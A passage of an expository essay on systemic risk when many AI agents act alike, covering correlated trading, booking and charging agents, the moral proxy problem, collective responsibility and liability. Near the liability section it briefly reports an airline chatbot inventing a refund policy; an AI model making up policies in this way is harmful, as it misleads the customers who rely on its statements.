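The outcome changes if the agents defer to one another more in a crisis, when each is less sure of its own judgment. This is how Nagaraj and Lee's agents come to share a risk despite their different models and independent shocks. Suppose λ is 0.2 in calm times and 0.8 under stress, which occurs 2% of the time. With very many agents, the average harm is 1.25 units in calm times and 5 under stress. Expected shortfall over the worst 5% of outcomes is 2.75 units, and adding agents can't lower it further.

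A wider variety of models would not remove this risk, which is an important qualification to the case against monoculture. However, the agents in the example still need a common signal, such as a falling price, so that they all recognise the stress at about the same time. The values of λ here are illustrative, but researchers could estimate λ by giving an agent the same task several times and changing only what it sees other agents do.

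### From markets to shopping, booking and negotiating

Many AI agents will shop, book travel or negotiate for one person at a time rather than trade shares. Lessons from financial markets apply to them only under certain conditions.

Agents that act alike can cause systemic harm only if they compete for something scarce. Market traders always do, because each sale affects the price that others receive. A thousand assistants ordering printer paper usually don't, since shops can restock. Assistants booking hotel rooms during a festival are more like the traders. Suppose a town has 500 rooms, and 300 travellers each ask an assistant to secure a place to stay. Each assistant makes two bookings, both free to cancel, in case one falls through. The first 250 assistants take all 500 rooms. The other 50 travellers have nowhere to stay, although half the rooms will be empty unless the assistants cancel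 in time. Each booking costs its principal nothing and lowers her risk, so limiting the risk to each principal would not prevent the shortage.

The agents must also act alike. If half the assistants made only one booking each, there would be enough rooms for everyone. The tests of shared errors make similar behaviour plausible, but most used exam questions, and real users give their assistants different budgets, dates and preferences. Begin and colleagues found that giving ten copies of a model different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.60 to 0.44. Users' varied instructions might likewise make assistants less alike without making them independent. If negotiating agents share a model, a seller who learned to exploit one might also be able to exploit the others.

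Similar advice also may not lead to similar actions, because people can ignore it. On 179 forecasting questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch, Spiro did not detect any influence of the models' views on human forecasters' predictions. This is weak reassurance, because the test would have detected an effect of the size Spiro estimated only about 23% of the time, and the forecasters were unusually skilled. People also have no chance to disagree beforehand when an assistant is allowed to book or buy without asking.

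How fast the problem develops determines whether anyone can correct it. If the hotel bookings built up over several months, hotels could start charging deposits and travellers could change their plans. If a cancelled flight sent every assistant looking for a room within the same minute, there would be little time for either. Spare capacity can prevent a shortage even when bookings come quickly. With 600 rooms in the town, all 300 travellers could hold two bookings and nobody would go without a room.

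A shortage can grow like a fall in prices, but only if the agents also respond to it by demanding more. If assistants noticed that rooms were disappearing and began to make three bookings each, the shortage would worsen and prompt more bookings, just as forced sales lead to more forced sales. If they kept to two, the harm would stop at 50 travellers without rooms, which would be unpleasant for them but hardly a systemic failure.

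Failures in essential services could be more serious. Besides their scenario of herding on an electricity grid, Darius and colleagues describe one in which AI agents help administer social welfare. Hammond and colleagues' *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) surveys a wider range of dangers, including destabilising dynamics. Both works show how such failures could happen but don't establish how often they do.

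The grid is a worrying case. Suppose 1,000 electric cars each need four hours of charging at 7 kilowatts during an eight-hour night. If charging were spread evenly through the night, they would draw 3.5 megawatts. If every car's agent chose the same four cheapest hours, they would draw 7 megawatts, which could overload a local network built for 5 megawatts. All four conditions could hold at once, because the network has a fixed capacity, the agents see the same prices, they can start charging within seconds, and there may be little spare capacity. The danger would be greatest in neighbourhoods where one company's software controlled most of the chargers, and smaller where prices rose quickly enough to shift some charging to other hours.

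## Whose attitude to risk should an agent adopt when many agents act at once?

When 1,000 electric cars run the same charging software, each driver cares about one car, but the developer decides how all of them draw power. In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, the philosopher Johanna Thoma (2022) asks whether an agent should stand in for someone like the driver or someone like the developer, and calls this the "moral proxy problem".

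From the low-level perspective, an agent stands in for the person who would otherwise have made the choice, usually its user, so its designer should consider the choice as that person faces it. From the high-level perspective, the agent stands in for someone who can set the behaviour of many agents, such as a designer or regulator, so its designer should consider all the similar choices the agents will make. Thoma argues that the two perspectives can call for different attitudes to risk, even when the agents do not affect one another.

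### Risk aversion about value itself

Someone who prefers £100 for certain to a 50% chance of £300 is risk-averse about money, because the gamble is worth £150 on average. Thoma distinguishes two possible reasons. The first is that extra money matters less to her the more she has. If the utility of a sum, meaning its value to her, is the square root of the number of pounds, £100 has a utility of 10 and £300 has a utility of about 17.3. The gamble's expected utility is about 8.7, so she maximises her expected utility by taking the £100.

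The second possibility is that every pound matters equally to her but she still prefers certainty. Thoma calls this pure risk aversion, because it concerns risk to value itself. Expected utility theory rules it out if "utility" measures how good an outcome really is, but can allow it if utilities are just numbers that represent a person's consistent preferences.

Standard agent design relies on the first meaning of utility. Designers write an objective function, which scores how well each outcome meets the agent's goals, and program or train the agent to maximise its average score. Such an agent is neutral about risk to the score. A designer could make it more cautious by giving less credit for each further gain, but the score would then no longer measure how good the outcomes are. Thoma claims only that designers usually adopt neutrality without asking whether they should, not that it is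 wrong.

Designers of language models rarely write down a value for every outcome, but recent models often behave as if their designers had. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models either a 50% chance of 20 tokens or a guaranteed amount between 5 and 15. GPT-4.1 valued the gamble at about 7.6 tokens and GPT-5.6 at about 9.5, which the researchers count as perfectly risk-neutral. Claude Opus 5 was more risk-averse, and Claude Opus 5.5 even more so, so more capable models do not inevitably become risk-neutral. The tests used only even odds, and the researchers warn that the results may not predict what agents do in real tasks.

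### One rescue and a hundred

In Thoma's main example, an automated rescue centre can send its only team to one of two accidents. At the first, the team will save one person for certain. At the second, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and a 50% chance of saving nobody. All lives count equally, so the safe choice can't be justified by saying that the second and third lives matter less than the first.

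A risk-neutral agent would choose the second accident, where a 50% chance of saving three people saves 1.5 on average, over the first, where it would save one person for certain. Thoma thinks a human coordinator could choose the first without being irrational or immoral. She adds that a risk-neutral agent would have to choose the second even if the chance of saving three people were only 34%, because the average would be 1.02, which is still more than one.

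Suppose a designer must choose one policy for 100 such choices, whose outcomes are independent. Always choosing the safe accident saves 100 people. Always gambling saves 150 on average, and saves fewer than 100 only if 33 or fewer of the gambles succeed. The probability of that is about 0.04%, well within the 0.5% limit that Thoma gives. Even a fairly cautious designer would find it hard to justify the safe policy.

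The smaller the gamble's average advantage, the more choices it takes to reach such near-certainty. With a 34% chance of success, gambling 100 times would save fewer than 100 people about 46% of the time. The designer would need more than 30,000 independent choices before the chance of doing worse than the safe policy fell below 0.5%. Thoma's argument is therefore strongest for agents that face the same kind of choice very often.

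Her second example comes closer to this. A self-driving car can stay in its lane, with a 0.3% chance of killing one person at the roadside, or change lanes, with a 0.1% chance of killing two people in another car. One driver might reasonably stay in lane to avoid any chance of killing two people. But over 100,000 independent choices, staying in lane would kill 300 people on average, and changing lanes would kill 200. The chance that changing lanes would kill more than 250 is only about 0.7%.

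### Samuelson's fallacy of large numbers

In *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), the economist Paul Samuelson described a colleague who refused to bet on a coin toss that would win him $200 or lose him $100, but said he would accept 100 such bets. The rescue case has the same structure, because each gamble saves either two more people than the safe choice or one fewer. The colleague would likewise lose money overall only if he won 33 or fewer of the 100 tosses.

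Samuelson nevertheless thought his colleague was wrong to accept the 100 tosses. Suppose the colleague would refuse a single toss at any level of wealth he might reach during the sequence. After 99 tosses he would refuse the last one, however much he had won or lost, so he must prefer 99 tosses to 100. By the same reasoning he must prefer 98 to 99, and so on down to none. If he maximises expected utility, he must therefore refuse the whole sequence. An almost certain overall win doesn't justify accepting, because he could now lose $10,000.

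Samuelson acknowledged that this proof has limits. A long sequence might be worth taking if the colleague would accept single tosses once richer. Ross (1999), in *Adding Risks*, notes that some behavioural economists think it wrong-headed to refuse a long series of good bets out of faith in expected utility theory. Thoma does not need to settle this dispute, because in her example one person makes the single choice and someone else makes the 100, so nobody is being inconsistent.

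Samuelson also distinguished adding risks from subdividing them. An insurance company that insures twice as many ships can lose twice as much. The risk to each of the company's owners falls only if the company also shares its losses among more owners. In the same way, the colleague should have asked for 100 tosses that each paid $2 or cost $1.

This distinction weakens the case for making trading agents risk-neutral, even if their results are independent. Suppose a designer makes all 1,000 investors' agents risk-neutral because doing so will almost certainly increase the investors' total wealth. An investor who loses money still bears the whole loss, and the other investors' gains do not compensate her. Total wealth is therefore a poor measure of how well the agents have served 1,000 separate principals, although total lives saved may be the right measure for a rescue service. Thoma sets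 aside most questions about how risk should be distributed among people.

### When one event decides many outcomes

Thoma says explicitly that the outcomes in her examples are independent. The calculations below go beyond her argument by dropping that assumption.

Suppose all 100 accidents happen in the same storm, and the storm alone determines whether the risky rescues all succeed or all fail. Always attempting the risky rescue then saves either 300 people or nobody, with equal probability. It still saves 150 on average, but half the time it does worse than the safe policy. The designer faces the same choice as the single coordinator, with 100 times as many lives at stake. If the coordinator may reasonably prefer certainty, it seems the designer may too.

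In less extreme cases, the storm affects the chance of success but doesn't determine every outcome. For example, it might be equally likely to be mild or severe, and each risky rescue might have a 70% chance of success in a mild storm and a 30% chance in a severe one. The correlation between the outcomes of any two risky rescues is then 0.16.

How much this matters to a risk-averse designer depends on how she values a gamble. The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility, which Thoma cites, permits pure risk aversion by giving more weight to worse outcomes. One simple version values a gamble at the average of the worse of two independent draws from it. For a single risky rescue, both draws come out at three lives only 25% of the time, so the gamble is worth 0.75 lives to her, and she would prefer to save one person for certain. The table shows how she would value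 100 rescues.

| Policy and what links the outcomes | Average saved | Chance of saving fewer than 100 | Value to the risk-averse designer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble, independent outcomes | 150 | 0.04% | 142 |
| Gamble, success rate of 60% or 40% depending on the storm | 150 | 5% | 131 |
| Gamble, success rate of 70% or 30% depending on the storm | 150 | 39% | 116 |
| Gamble, storm decides everything | 150 | 50% | 75 |
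| **Always choose the safe rescue** | 100 | 0% | 100 |

Moderate correlation weakens the case for gambling but does not necessarily defeat it. This designer would switch to the safe policy only if the two success rates were further apart than about 81% and 19%. A more cautious designer would switch at a smaller gap, and a risk-neutral one would gamble in every case. Correlation therefore removes Thoma's reason for thinking that even a risk-averse designer should make her agents risk-neutral, but it doesn't show that neutrality is wrong.

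Making more choices does not always help either. With 10,000 rescues instead of 100, the chance that gambling does worse than the safe policy falls to practically zero if the success rates are 60% and 40%. But if they are 70% and 30%, the chance rises from 39% to 50%, because each gamble in a severe storm saves only 0.9 people on average, and repeating it makes a worse result more certain. As with the variance of an average loss, making more choices removes only the part of the risk that the choices do not share.

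Agents can also share a mistake about the odds. Suppose every self-driving car runs the same software, which estimates a 0.1% chance of a crash when changing lanes, but the true chance is 0.2%. Over 100,000 choices, changing lanes would kill 400 people on average, compared with 300 if the cars stayed in lane. Because every car makes the same error, it would not average out over many choices.

### The case for each perspective

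One of Thoma's main arguments for the low-level perspective is liberal neutrality, the principle that governments and companies should not impose one answer where reasonable people disagree. People reasonably disagree about how cautious to be, so agents could come with risk settings that users adjust. Thoma points out that calling fixed settings paternalistic assumes the choice is the user's to make.

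This assumption is much more plausible for some risks than for others. An investor has a strong claim to decide how much of her own money to risk, but a weaker claim to decide how much her agent may add to the risk of a market crash, because a crash would mostly harm third parties.

Thoma also argues that users may feel responsible for what their agents do. They choose to use the agent, may have to supervise it, and may have to live with the memory of seeing it cause harm. It would be a heavy burden to feel responsible for a decision they would never have made, such as abandoning someone whom the team could certainly have saved. This matters less for a trading agent, whose user may never find out that its sales contributed to a crisis.

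The main argument for the high-level perspective is that it leads to better aggregate outcomes. A designer who makes thousands of agents cautious, because each user would be cautious, may know that more people will almost certainly die as a result. To design on behalf of individual users, she has to ignore the consequences of her own decision. But the high-level perspective also gives companies or governments control over choices that many people used to make separately, and it would sometimes lead agents to act against even careful human judgment. In a shorter article, Thoma concludes that the right perspective may depend on the context.

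She thinks users and designers cannot avoid the problem by negotiating, because they would first have to agree on whether to discuss one choice or thousands. This seems too strong, since they could compare complete policies by their effects on individual users and their total effect. One such policy might let users adjust their own risk within bounds that keep the combined risk acceptable.

#### Rules that users would choose for themselves

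The conflict is smaller when one agent's behaviour affects another's results. Thoma notes that users may then prefer a common rule to making their own choices. Car owners, for instance, might all benefit from coordinated driving that prevents traffic jams. This doesn't apply to her rescue case, because a common policy doesn't improve the odds of any individual rescue.

Trading agents do affect one another's results. In the earlier example of the selling loop, if every agent's assets are 10 times its equity, bad news that would by itself lower the price by 1% lowers it by about 1.8%, and each agent loses about 18% of its equity. An investor who cuts only her own agent's ratio of assets to equity to 5 reduces her loss to about 9%, but gives up roughly half her gains in good years. If all the investors cut their ratios to 5, each gives up about the same gains but loses only about 6%, because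 there is less forced selling.

An investor might therefore reject a lower ratio for herself alone but support one that applied to everyone. The rule would give her a better option than she could get alone, so she could support it without giving up her own attitude to risk or adopting the designer's perspective.

### Proxy agents and off-the-shelf tools

*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024), a paper funded by OpenAI, proposes two models of how an AI agent could relate to its user. The first is a proxy agent, which represents its user and should copy her attitude to risk. The second is an off-the-shelf tool, which is a means of getting good results, so its developer sets its attitude to risk or allows only a narrow range.

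They compare the second model to a menu of retirement funds. In one example, a conservative portfolio with 30% in shares would have returned 8.1% a year from 1970 to 2014, with a maximum loss of 14%. An aggressive portfolio with 80% in shares would have returned 10% a year, with a maximum loss of 44.4%. A saver can choose between them without judging every investment.

These models do not match Thoma's two perspectives exactly. A developer who sets a tool's attitude to risk may still consider only what is best for each user individually. Taking control away from users therefore does not guarantee that anyone will consider the agents' combined effect.

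Which model suits a user depends partly on why she cares about risk. Suppose a financial adviser gambles a cautious client's savings and wins. If the client was cautious only to protect her money, she has lost nothing. But if she objects to anyone gambling with her savings, the adviser has harmed her even though she is richer. People who object to the gamble itself have more reason to want a proxy.

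Proxies may be difficult to build because people's attitudes to risk are hard to measure. The same person may buy both insurance and lottery tickets, and choices between hypothetical bets are poor predictors of what people actually do. Clatterbuck and colleagues think that people's general descriptions of their attitudes are more reliable but less precise.

If a developer doesn't know a user's attitude, Buchak recommends assuming the most cautious one within reason. For example, someone who drives a carpool should fix broken seatbelts before setting out, even if the passengers would rather be on time. Clatterbuck and colleagues reply that excessive caution can harm people too, since a client with an overcautious adviser may retire with much less money. Another objection is that giving many agents the same cautious attitude could make them withdraw from a market together, as many market makers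 did in the flash crash.

Developers can also combine the two models. Clatterbuck and colleagues list, as one option, an agent that copies its user's attitude unless that attitude is unreasonable. They mostly have reckless individuals in mind, such as someone who wants to put all her savings into lottery tickets. The correlated rescue case suggests that developers may also need to restrict attitudes that are reasonable for one user but dangerous when thousands of agents face the same event.

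#### Harm to society

Clatterbuck and colleagues recognise that agents can serve their users and developers well and still harm everyone else. Many risk-seeking agents could drive up prices and force cautious people to take more risk to compete. They compare this to traffic in Chicago, where careful drivers sometimes have to speed because driving much more slowly than everyone else is dangerous. They also warn that automated systems, which are fast, numerous and often correlated, have already had unpredictable effects such as flash crashes.

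However, Clatterbuck and colleagues also suggest that agents could make risk aversion less sensible by letting people repeat important choices many times. Many people would refuse a coin toss that paid $1,000 or cost $750, but would accept 100 of them. The average gain is $125 a toss, not the $250 they give, and the chance of losing money over 100 independent tosses is about 7%. But if one toss decided all 100 bets, there would be a 50% chance of losing $75,000. So automation makes risk-taking safer only if the additional bets have independent outcomes.

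If agents acted as proxies and copied their users' different attitudes to risk, they would probably reach their limits at different times, and some might be able to buy while others had to sell. Neither Thoma nor Clatterbuck and colleagues discuss this possible advantage for society. A single off-the-shelf tool would remove the variety in attitudes, and a short menu of tools would preserve only some of it. The benefit of proxies could be small, because most people are risk-averse (between 56% and 81% of participants in one set of experiments that Clatterbuck and colleagues cite).

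## Is anyone at fault when every agent kept within its limit?

Suppose 1,000 trading agents sell in a falling market, each to stay within its own principal's limit, and together they turn a small fall into a collapse that costs outsiders $10 million. Every principal can truthfully say that her agent took only risks she had accepted, and that the market would have collapsed even if her agent hadn't sold. Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, calls this kind of puzzle the problem of collective impact. Enough people could prevent a harm by acting differently, but no single act seems to make a difference.

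### Consent and the risk to others

Imposing a risk on someone isn't always wrong. Every driver puts pedestrians at slight risk, and a ban on all such risks would forbid most of ordinary life. People usually judge a risk by how likely and how bad the harm is, how burdensome it would be to avoid, and whether those exposed get anything in return. Some philosophers also object to the exposure itself, because it takes away a person's safe options even if nothing goes wrong.

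Consent can answer these objections only for the person who gives it. An investor who accepts a 1% chance of losing $100,000 has little to complain about if she loses it. The other 999 investors have accepted possible losses from their own agents' decisions, and perhaps the ordinary effects of trading alongside others. A shopkeeper whose bank stops lending after a crash accepted none of this risk and had no share of the trading profits.

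Adding very little to the risk is not a defence either. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines nuclear engineers who ignore any chance of one in a million or less. If every component of every reactor has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe each day, there will soon be a catastrophe. A million independent risks of that size give a 63% chance of at least one catastrophe.

### What the sellers do together

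Parfit's best-known example has 1,000 torturers and 1,000 victims. Each torturer used to cause a different victim severe pain by turning that victim's switch 1,000 times. Now each torturer presses a button that turns every victim's switch once. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes any victim's pain noticeably worse.

Parfit thought that each torturer still acts just as wrongly, and gave two possible explanations. Each torturer may add an unnoticeable amount of pain to 1,000 people, which amounts to severe pain for one. Alternatively, an act that harms nobody by itself may still be wrong if it belongs to a group of acts that together cause harm. He preferred to rely on the second explanation because fewer people would dispute it. In cases like the torturers', he applied it only to people who know the facts and believe that enough others will act the same way.

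Applied to the market, this principle condemns a sale only if the principal understood the danger and the sellers had a better joint alternative. The torturers could all stop without hurting anyone, but trading agents that all refuse to sell may all fail if the shock is large enough, as the earlier comparison of accounts with and without a limit showed. A better joint alternative is therefore more likely after a small shock than after a large one.

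Parfit later withdrew the appeal to groups in a rough draft, *What We Together Do* (1988). He discusses two people who do best if both choose B, second best if both choose A, and badly if they choose differently. If both choose A, each has done the best he could, given what the other did. Parfit suggests that each has then acted rightly, even though they have together acted wrongly in the sense that they missed a better outcome. He adds that only individuals can deserve blame, so if each is blameless, nobody is to blame.

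Traders who sell because they fear others will sell are in much the same position. They would all do better if everyone held, but a trader who held alone would do worse than one who sold with the rest. On Parfit's later view, a market can reach the worse result without anyone being at fault. He expected people to reach the best outcome if they trust one another to aim for it, but a trader in a falling market has good reason to expect others to sell.

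### What one sale can be expected to do

In *Do I Make a Difference?*, Kagan (2011) tries to explain what is wrong with the individual act without appealing to groups. Suppose a butcher orders another 25 chickens whenever he has sold 25. Most purchases change nothing, but each has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order, so on average each purchase leads to one more chicken being raised. More generally, if n acts cause a total harm B and each is equally likely to be the trigger, the expected harm from each is B/n. If B exceeds the acts' total benefit, and each act provides an equal share of that benefit, each does more expected harm than good.

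The argument assumes that the harm depends on individual acts. *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013) suggests that either many contributions each do a little harm or a few trigger a lot, with about the same expected harm either way.

Feedback strengthens the argument when the selling dies out. In the earlier leverage example, a 1% fall led to a total fall of about 1.8182% when all 1,000 agents sold. If one had refused, the total would have been about 1.8167%. Outsiders who had to sell $1 billion of the shares would lose about $15,000 from the difference, of which about $8,000 comes from the agent's own sale and the rest from other agents selling in response. Society doesn't lose all of this, because whoever buys the shares pays less. Still, Parfit warns against ignoring such small, scattered effects. He describes commuters who each save some time by driving but might each delay a thousand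 others by two seconds.

Forced selling deepens the fall by about 0.8 percentage points in total, but the 1,000 individual effects add up to about 1.5 because each includes other agents' reactions. B/n counts only the agent's own sale, so it understates the agent's full effect.

The argument can fail entirely if the market collapses all at once. Suppose outsiders lose $10 million if at least 500 of the 1,000 agents sell. One agent's sale then affects the loss only if exactly 499 of the others sell.

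| How the other 999 agents behave | Chance of collapse | Chance that one more sale causes it | Expected harm from that sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each independently has a 50% chance of selling | about 50% | 2.5% | $250,000 |
| Any number from 0 to 999 is equally likely to sell | about 50% | 0.1% | $10,000 |
| Either all sell or none does | 50% | 0% | $0 |

The last row is a case that a shared model might produce. Kagan's simplest formula doesn't apply to it, because the formula assumes that one of the acts triggers the harm. If all 1,000 agents sell when 500 would have been enough, no single sale triggers the crash. The agents' similarity allows them to cause a crash together, but it also removes this reason for blaming any one of them.

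Feedback can give one agent far more influence than its size suggests. Suppose 1,000 agents have loss limits at slightly different prices, and each sale lowers the price just enough to breach the next agent's limit. If the first agent refused to sell, no other agent would have to. An agent that didn't know its place in the sequence could expect its refusal to prevent about 500 sales, including its own.

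Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism and the problem with the expected consequences response*, disputes the kind of argument that Kagan makes. According to a version of his objection that Nefsky describes in *Climate Change and Individual Obligations*, even if one car trip pushes emissions over a harmful threshold, other people's emissions would have crossed it an instant later. Similarly, in a busy market, some other trade might soon have breached the next agent's limit.

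Nefsky points out that a trip could still make a difference if global emissions peaked exactly at a threshold, though she thinks this is highly unlikely. A market equivalent is easier to imagine, because a fall in price may end within minutes. A sale near the lowest price could push the price past a limit it would otherwise never have reached.

Another reply is that the atmosphere is chaotic, so even a tiny disturbance could change a storm. Nefsky answers that the disturbance is as likely to make the storm milder as worse, so these effects cancel out on average. We can't expect the same of forced selling, because a sale in a falling market pushes similar accounts towards their limits.

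### Helping without making a difference

Nefsky's own solution is that an act can help to bring about an outcome without making a difference to it. Asker (2023), in *The problem of collective impact*, sets out two conditions. The outcome must be able to fail partly because too few people act in the relevant way, and to occur partly because enough of them do. Asker's example is passengers bailing out a sinking ship. If infallible pumps will start in time, bailing is superfluous. Without the pumps, each bucket could help even if no single bucket determined whether the ship sank.

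For a trading agent, the outcome is that the market keeps working, and the relevant act is holding rather than selling. In the last row of the table, one agent cannot prevent a collapse by holding. But while the other agents' choices are still open, the market might survive partly because enough agents hold, so each has a reason to hold. That reason disappears once a collapse is certain, or if a central bank is certain to prevent one.

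Nefsky (2023) argues in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance* that belonging to a helpful group does not by itself give someone a reason to take part. Suppose 10,000 people can each add a pint of water to a cart that will supply 10,000 thirsty men. If another pint would be useless, it is hard to see why anyone should take part by adding one. And if taking part matters only because it expresses concern, people could express it just as well by holding up a banner and keeping their water.

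Asker argues that Nefsky's account fails the standards Nefsky sets for rival accounts. One is that the reason to act must be strong enough that a minor inconvenience doesn't outweigh it. This objection is serious for trading agents, because protecting a principal from ruin is a much stronger reason to sell than convenience.

Nefsky thinks the resulting obligation is imperfect: people must help often enough over time, but not on every occasion. This works reasonably well for climate change, where one person's flight this year and another's next year add to the same total. It works badly for market crashes. If 1,000 agents each stopped supporting the market on 5% of days, chosen independently, about 950 would still support it on any given day. If they shared a model and all stopped on the most dangerous 5% of days, none would support the market when support was needed.

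### The problem of many hands

Philosophers speak of a "problem of many hands" when so many people contribute to a harm that none of them seems responsible for it. Even a single AI agent can raise this problem. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) explains that the company that develops a model knows its weaknesses but not how customers will use it, while a user knows the purpose but may not know the weaknesses. Other companies may also adapt the model before it reaches the user. Reed and colleagues cite Fraser and Suzor's argument that holding someone accountable makes sense only if that person has both knowledge and control.

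In a crash, principals have little knowledge or control, because each can see only her own account and change only her own limit. They may still feel responsible, as Thoma points out.

A developer that supplies all 1,000 agents is in a different position. It can find out that they respond alike, and one design decision may determine whether they all sell. In the last row of the table, one agent's sale causes no expected harm, but a developer that could have made all the agents hold and didn't causes expected harm of 50% of $10 million, or $5 million. The developer is less responsible if the principals chose the limits and it could not have known how similar those limits were.

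If five developers each supply 200 agents, the same puzzle arises, because each developer can say that the other 800 agents would have caused the collapse anyway. But five companies can talk to one another, and Parfit notes that when the parties are few, as with nations or corporations, what one does may change what the others do.

A market operator sees every order on its market and can halt trading, but may know little about the same firms' positions elsewhere. A regulator can collect information from many firms and change the rules they follow, though rarely during a crash. Both could be at fault for failing to prevent the harm, even though neither sold anything.

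#### Does it matter that someone could foresee the harm?

Reed and colleagues cite Selbst's suggestion that many AI errors, perhaps most, are unforeseeable unless the system is transparent or explainable. Unforeseeability is a weaker excuse here, because selling at a limit isn't an error. Anyone who knows that the agents have similar limits and holdings can foresee that they will sell together, though not when.

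Knowing this does not make it more useful for one agent to hold its position once everyone else is selling, but it does give the agent's principal a reason to act earlier, by keeping the account well below its limit or supporting a rule that would apply to everyone. In 1984, Parfit held that someone who could have persuaded a group to do better ought to have done so. That duty can still hold despite his later change of mind, because persuading others is an individual act with its own effects. It is strongest for developers and market operators, who can influence many agents at once.

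### Negligence and shared liability

A negligence claim requires a failure to take reasonable care that caused foreseeable harm. A crash may be foreseeable, but it is hard to call a firm careless for enforcing an ordinary risk limit. It is also hard to show that the firm caused the loss, because the market would have fallen about as far without its sale. And courts are often reluctant to compensate purely financial losses that spread to many strangers.

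Existing AI cases are simpler. Better Markets, a US group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, cites two, each involving one company and identifiable customers. Air Canada had to pay after its chatbot invented a refund policy, and a court allowed families to sue the insurer UnitedHealth for allegedly using a model with a 90% error rate to deny care. Better Markets expects courts to move towards strict liability, under which a company would pay for harm its AI agents caused even if it had been careful. But a claimant would still have to show that that company's agent caused her loss.

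Joint and several liability lets a claimant recover her whole loss from any one of the wrongdoers who caused it. That wrongdoer can then seek contributions from the others. She would not have to divide up the harm, but she would still have to show that the defendant was a wrongdoer, which is what is in dispute. An investor with $1 million could face a bill for the whole $10 million. Better Markets describes joint liability among the companies in one product's supply chain, and argues that it gives each a reason to monitor its risks. That makes sense for a faulty model, but not for 1,000 separate investors whose agents all worked properly.

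Market-share liability makes each company pay in proportion to its share of sales. California's Supreme Court adopted it in 1980 for women harmed by DES, a drug their mothers had taken during pregnancy. Many companies had made the same drug, and the women could not find out whose pills had harmed them. In a market crash, trading records may show exactly who sold what, but no single sale was enough to cause the harm, so a court would need a different reason for dividing the damages.

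A court would also have to decide how to measure each agent's share of the harm. In the flash crash, for example, high-frequency traders would owe far more than the fund company if the court counted every contract they traded, but far less if it subtracted their purchases from their sales. If the court instead charged each agent for its whole effect on the price, including the reactions it provoked, the payments in the leverage example would exceed the total harm by about 80%.

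Most proposals on responsibility for AI agents deal with one agent at a time. Reed and colleagues would keep primary responsibility with the regulated firm that uses the agent, while holding other companies in the supply chain responsible according to their contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. They also cite a January 2026 consultation on how private law in England and Wales applies to AI harms, and a 2026 review for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, which warns that regulators may be unable to identify who is responsible for the results of an AI system's decisions. A UN model law on automated contracts makes the user responsible for a system's transactions, unless the other party knew or should have realised that the system was acting in an unintended way. These approaches would help someone harmed by a malfunctioning agent, but they would not identify a wrongdoer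 among 1,000 agents that worked as intended.

Better Markets comes closer to the problem by proposing that regulators treat the few companies whose models power most of the system as systemically important, and supervise them accordingly. This would place responsibility on companies that can change many agents at once. But it would not address agents that run on different companies' models and sell at the same time because their principals have similar limits.

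## Can each agent be charged for its share of the system's risk?

A regulator could charge each agent in advance for the risk it adds to the system without accusing anyone of carelessness, whereas a court has to find a wrongdoer after a crash.

Without a charge, principals have little reason to limit this risk. Suppose market crashes cost each of 1,000 investors an average of $5,000 a year, and each agent that adopts a tighter limit lowers that figure by $5 for everyone. Tightening her agent's limit costs an investor $2,000 a year in lost returns, after allowing for the extra safety of her own account. The table shows one investor's yearly cost.

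| | The other 999 keep loose limits | The other 999 tighten theirs |
|---|---|---|
| **She keeps a loose limit** | $5,000 | $5 |
| **She tightens her limit** | $6,995 | $2,000 |

Her tighter limit would be worth $5,000 a year to the 1,000 investors in total, but she would receive only $5 of that. Whatever the others do, she saves $1,995 by keeping her loose limit. If they all reason this way, each pays $5,000 instead of the $2,000 they would each pay with tighter limits. The table leaves out any benefit to people outside the market.

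Competition can make the problem worse. Brownlees and Engle (2017), in *SRISK*, point out that the higher profits of risky firms encourage others to raise their risk limits. Nagaraj and Lee find that, in a model of AI agents exposed to cyberattacks that can spread, the agents' owners similarly have too little incentive to spend on prevention. Left to themselves, they underspend, and the shortfall grows in proportion to how far the harm can spread.

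Each investor could be charged $4,995 a year for keeping a loose limit, which is what that limit costs the other investors. An investor who would lose $2,000 by tightening would now tighten, while one who would lose $8,000 would keep the loose limit and pay the charge. The right amount is hard to set when some agents add much more to the system's risk than others.

### Dividing up the worst outcomes

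Banks face a smaller version of this problem when they work out how much each trading desk adds to the bank's expected shortfall. They average the desk's losses over the days when the whole bank does worst. Acharya and colleagues apply the same method to a financial system, with banks in place of desks. If Lᵢ is agent i's loss, L is the total loss and E stands for an average, then:

E[L | system's worst outcomes] = sum over all agents of E[Lᵢ | system's worst outcomes]

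The left side is the system's expected shortfall, and each term on the right is one agent's share. The shares always add up to the total, because the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages.

Suppose each of 100 agents has a 1% chance a year of losing 100. Fifty fail together when a common shock occurs, and the other fifty fail independently.

| For each agent | Exposed to the common shock | Independent |
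|---|---|---|
| Chance of losing 100 | 1% | 1% |
| Its own expected shortfall, worst 1% | 100 | 100 |
| **Its share of the system's, worst 1%** | 100 | 1 |
| **Its share of the system's, worst 5%** | 20 | 4 |

A supervisor who checked the agents one at a time could not tell the two kinds apart. But the system's worst 1% of years are those when the shock occurs. In those years each exposed agent loses 100, while each independent agent has a 1% chance of failing and loses 1 on average. The system's expected shortfall is 5,050, and the exposed agents account for 5,000 of it.

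The last row shows that the shares depend on how extreme an outcome the regulator cares about. The shock accounts for only a fifth of the worst 5% of outcomes, and the rest are years in which at least two independent agents happen to fail. An exposed agent's share is then five times an independent agent's, not 100 times. Which figure to use depends on how much harm outsiders can absorb, so statistics can't settle it.

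This method gives each agent a share of the losses even in a crash where no single sale made a difference.

However, an agent's share reflects what it loses, which may differ from the harm it does. A trading agent that sells early may lose little while pushing down the price for everyone else. One that holds on may lose heavily and be charged more, even though it helped to steady the market. To fix this, the regulator would have to base each agent's charge on the losses it causes others, which are much harder to measure than its own.

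### Three ways to measure a firm's share

#### CoVaR

Adrian and Brunnermeier (2016), in *CoVaR*, start from one firm's distress and measure how much worse the system's prospects then are. Their main measure is:

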